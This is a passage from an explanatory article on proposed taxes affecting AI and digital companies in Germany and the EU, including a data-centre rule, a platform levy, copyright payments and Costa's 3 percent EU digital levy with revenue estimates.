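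The rule was also much easier to agree on than an AI tax. It amends an existing tax, officials can check a site's electrical capacity, and the US government has little reason to object. It mainly hurts cities with head offices, while an AI revenue tax would hurt some of the world's largest companies and possibly their German customers, among others.

### How far each measure has come

| Step | AI tax | Platform levy | Data-centre rule |
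|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreement or committee decision | None reported | Promise to examine it, 2025 | Decision of 2 July 2026 |
| Who or what it covers | Undefined | Online platforms that use media content | Companies that only run data centres |
| Rate or formula | None | 10 percent in Weimer's proposal | 90 percent electrical capacity, 10 percent wages |
| Who gets the money | The labour market, in Wildberger's first version | The media industry | Municipalities |
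| Government bill | None reported | None reported | Cabinet adopted it on 2 September 2026 |

The AI tax has made less progress than even the stalled platform levy, because the coalition has not agreed in writing to examine it. Klingbeil could start an examination without such an agreement, but he would need the Union's support to get a bill through the cabinet.

### Copyright payments from AI vendors

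In a formal statement on copyright in November, the government proposed a new European system under which AI vendors would make payments. Its purpose was different from that of the AI tax, but the headline of dpa-AFX's 27 November report, *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), roughly "Government wants to make AI providers pay", could easily be mistaken for news about the tax.

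The money would go to authors, musicians and other creators, whose work now competes with AI-generated texts, songs and videos. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* adds that the government wants better protection for media companies. Such a system might pay a translator if an AI vendor had used her books, but it would pay nothing to a call-centre worker who lost his job to the vendor's model.

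Copyright may have been easier for the coalition because the law already lets creators demand payment for the use of their work. The law on social contributions offers no comparable starting point for Wildberger's tax.

### An EU levy on digital revenue

The EU could introduce a digital tax before Germany does. EU governments are negotiating the 2028 to 2034 budget, for which the European Commission had proposed 2 trillion euros and a new charge on large companies. In October, *Digitalsteuer über drei Ecken* (Rudl, 2026) described a media report that the Commission was reworking the charge into what could become a digital tax under another name.

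European Council President Costa presented a compromise on 21 November (European Council, *Multiannual Financial Framework*, 2026). He wanted to cut the budget by almost 200 billion euros and replace the disputed company charge with a 3 percent digital levy (Euronews, *EU budget*, 2026).

The levy would cover revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation such as marketplaces, and user data, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, Costa propone tassa digitale del 3% per il nuovo bilancio* (2026). It would apply only to companies with at least 50 million euros in annual revenue from digital services in the EU and more than 750 million euros in revenue worldwide.

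Most AI revenue seems to fall outside these categories. Suppose a US vendor earns 1 billion euros a year in the EU, with 900 million from subscriptions and access to its models and 100 million from advertisements in its chatbot. Costa's levy would take 3 million euros, while a 3 percent tax on all the vendor's AI revenue would take 30 million. The taxed share could rise if chatbots replace search engines and online shops, because vendors would then earn more from advertisements and commissions.

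Revenue estimates vary with the levy's design. Costa expects roughly 5 billion euros a year, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue EU-Digitalsteuer soll Streit um Haushalt entschärfen* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a campaign group that opposes the levy, expects about 35 billion over seven years, which is the same annual amount. In September, Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) gave a figure five times as high in its headline. At a 3 percent rate, raising 5 billion euros requires about 167 billion in taxable revenue and raising 25 billion requires more than 830 billion, so the higher estimate probably assumed a broader tax or a higher rate.

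The money would go into the EU budget, not to German workers. It could help Germany indirectly, because the member states would otherwise have to find the same 5 billion euros themselves or spend less. Germany pays roughly a quarter of national contributions, so its share would be about 1.2 billion euros a year, enough to retrain 60,000 people at 20,000 euros each. But the finance minister would not have this money to hand out, because the levy would only limit the rise in national contributions. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* reported on 4 December that under Costa's plan, average contributions would still rise from 0.80 to 0.82 percent of national income.

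Merz rejected the compromise as too expensive, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz lehnt auch neuen Vorschlag für EU-Budget ab* (2026). He was objecting to the budget's size, and a government that wants to limit its own contributions has a reason to welcome other income. A special summit on the budget began on 26 November, as Bitkom noted when it attacked the levy. By 2 December, EU governments had decided to try again to introduce a digital tax, and Germany no longer seemed to be holding it back, according to Rudl's *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026). Rudl attributes the opening partly to Trump's political weakness at home.

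The levy is far from becoming law. The Commission first proposed an EU-wide digital tax in 2018, and that plan remains on hold. Costa wants the Council, where national ministers meet, to put the necessary directive back on its agenda in 2027. The Commission sees broad support but says a lot of work remains, EconoTimes reported. EU tax directives need the consent of all 27 governments, so a single country could block this one.

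Trautvetter had hoped in 2025 that a German levy would help bring about a European one. Instead, a European levy could now make the German platform levy unnecessary, because both would tax advertising revenue. If both applied, a platform would owe 13 percent on its German advertising sales. The EU levy would be a much poorer substitute for an AI tax, because it would not cover chatbot subscriptions. A government that wanted to tax those would still have to persuade the other member states to add them, or write its own law.
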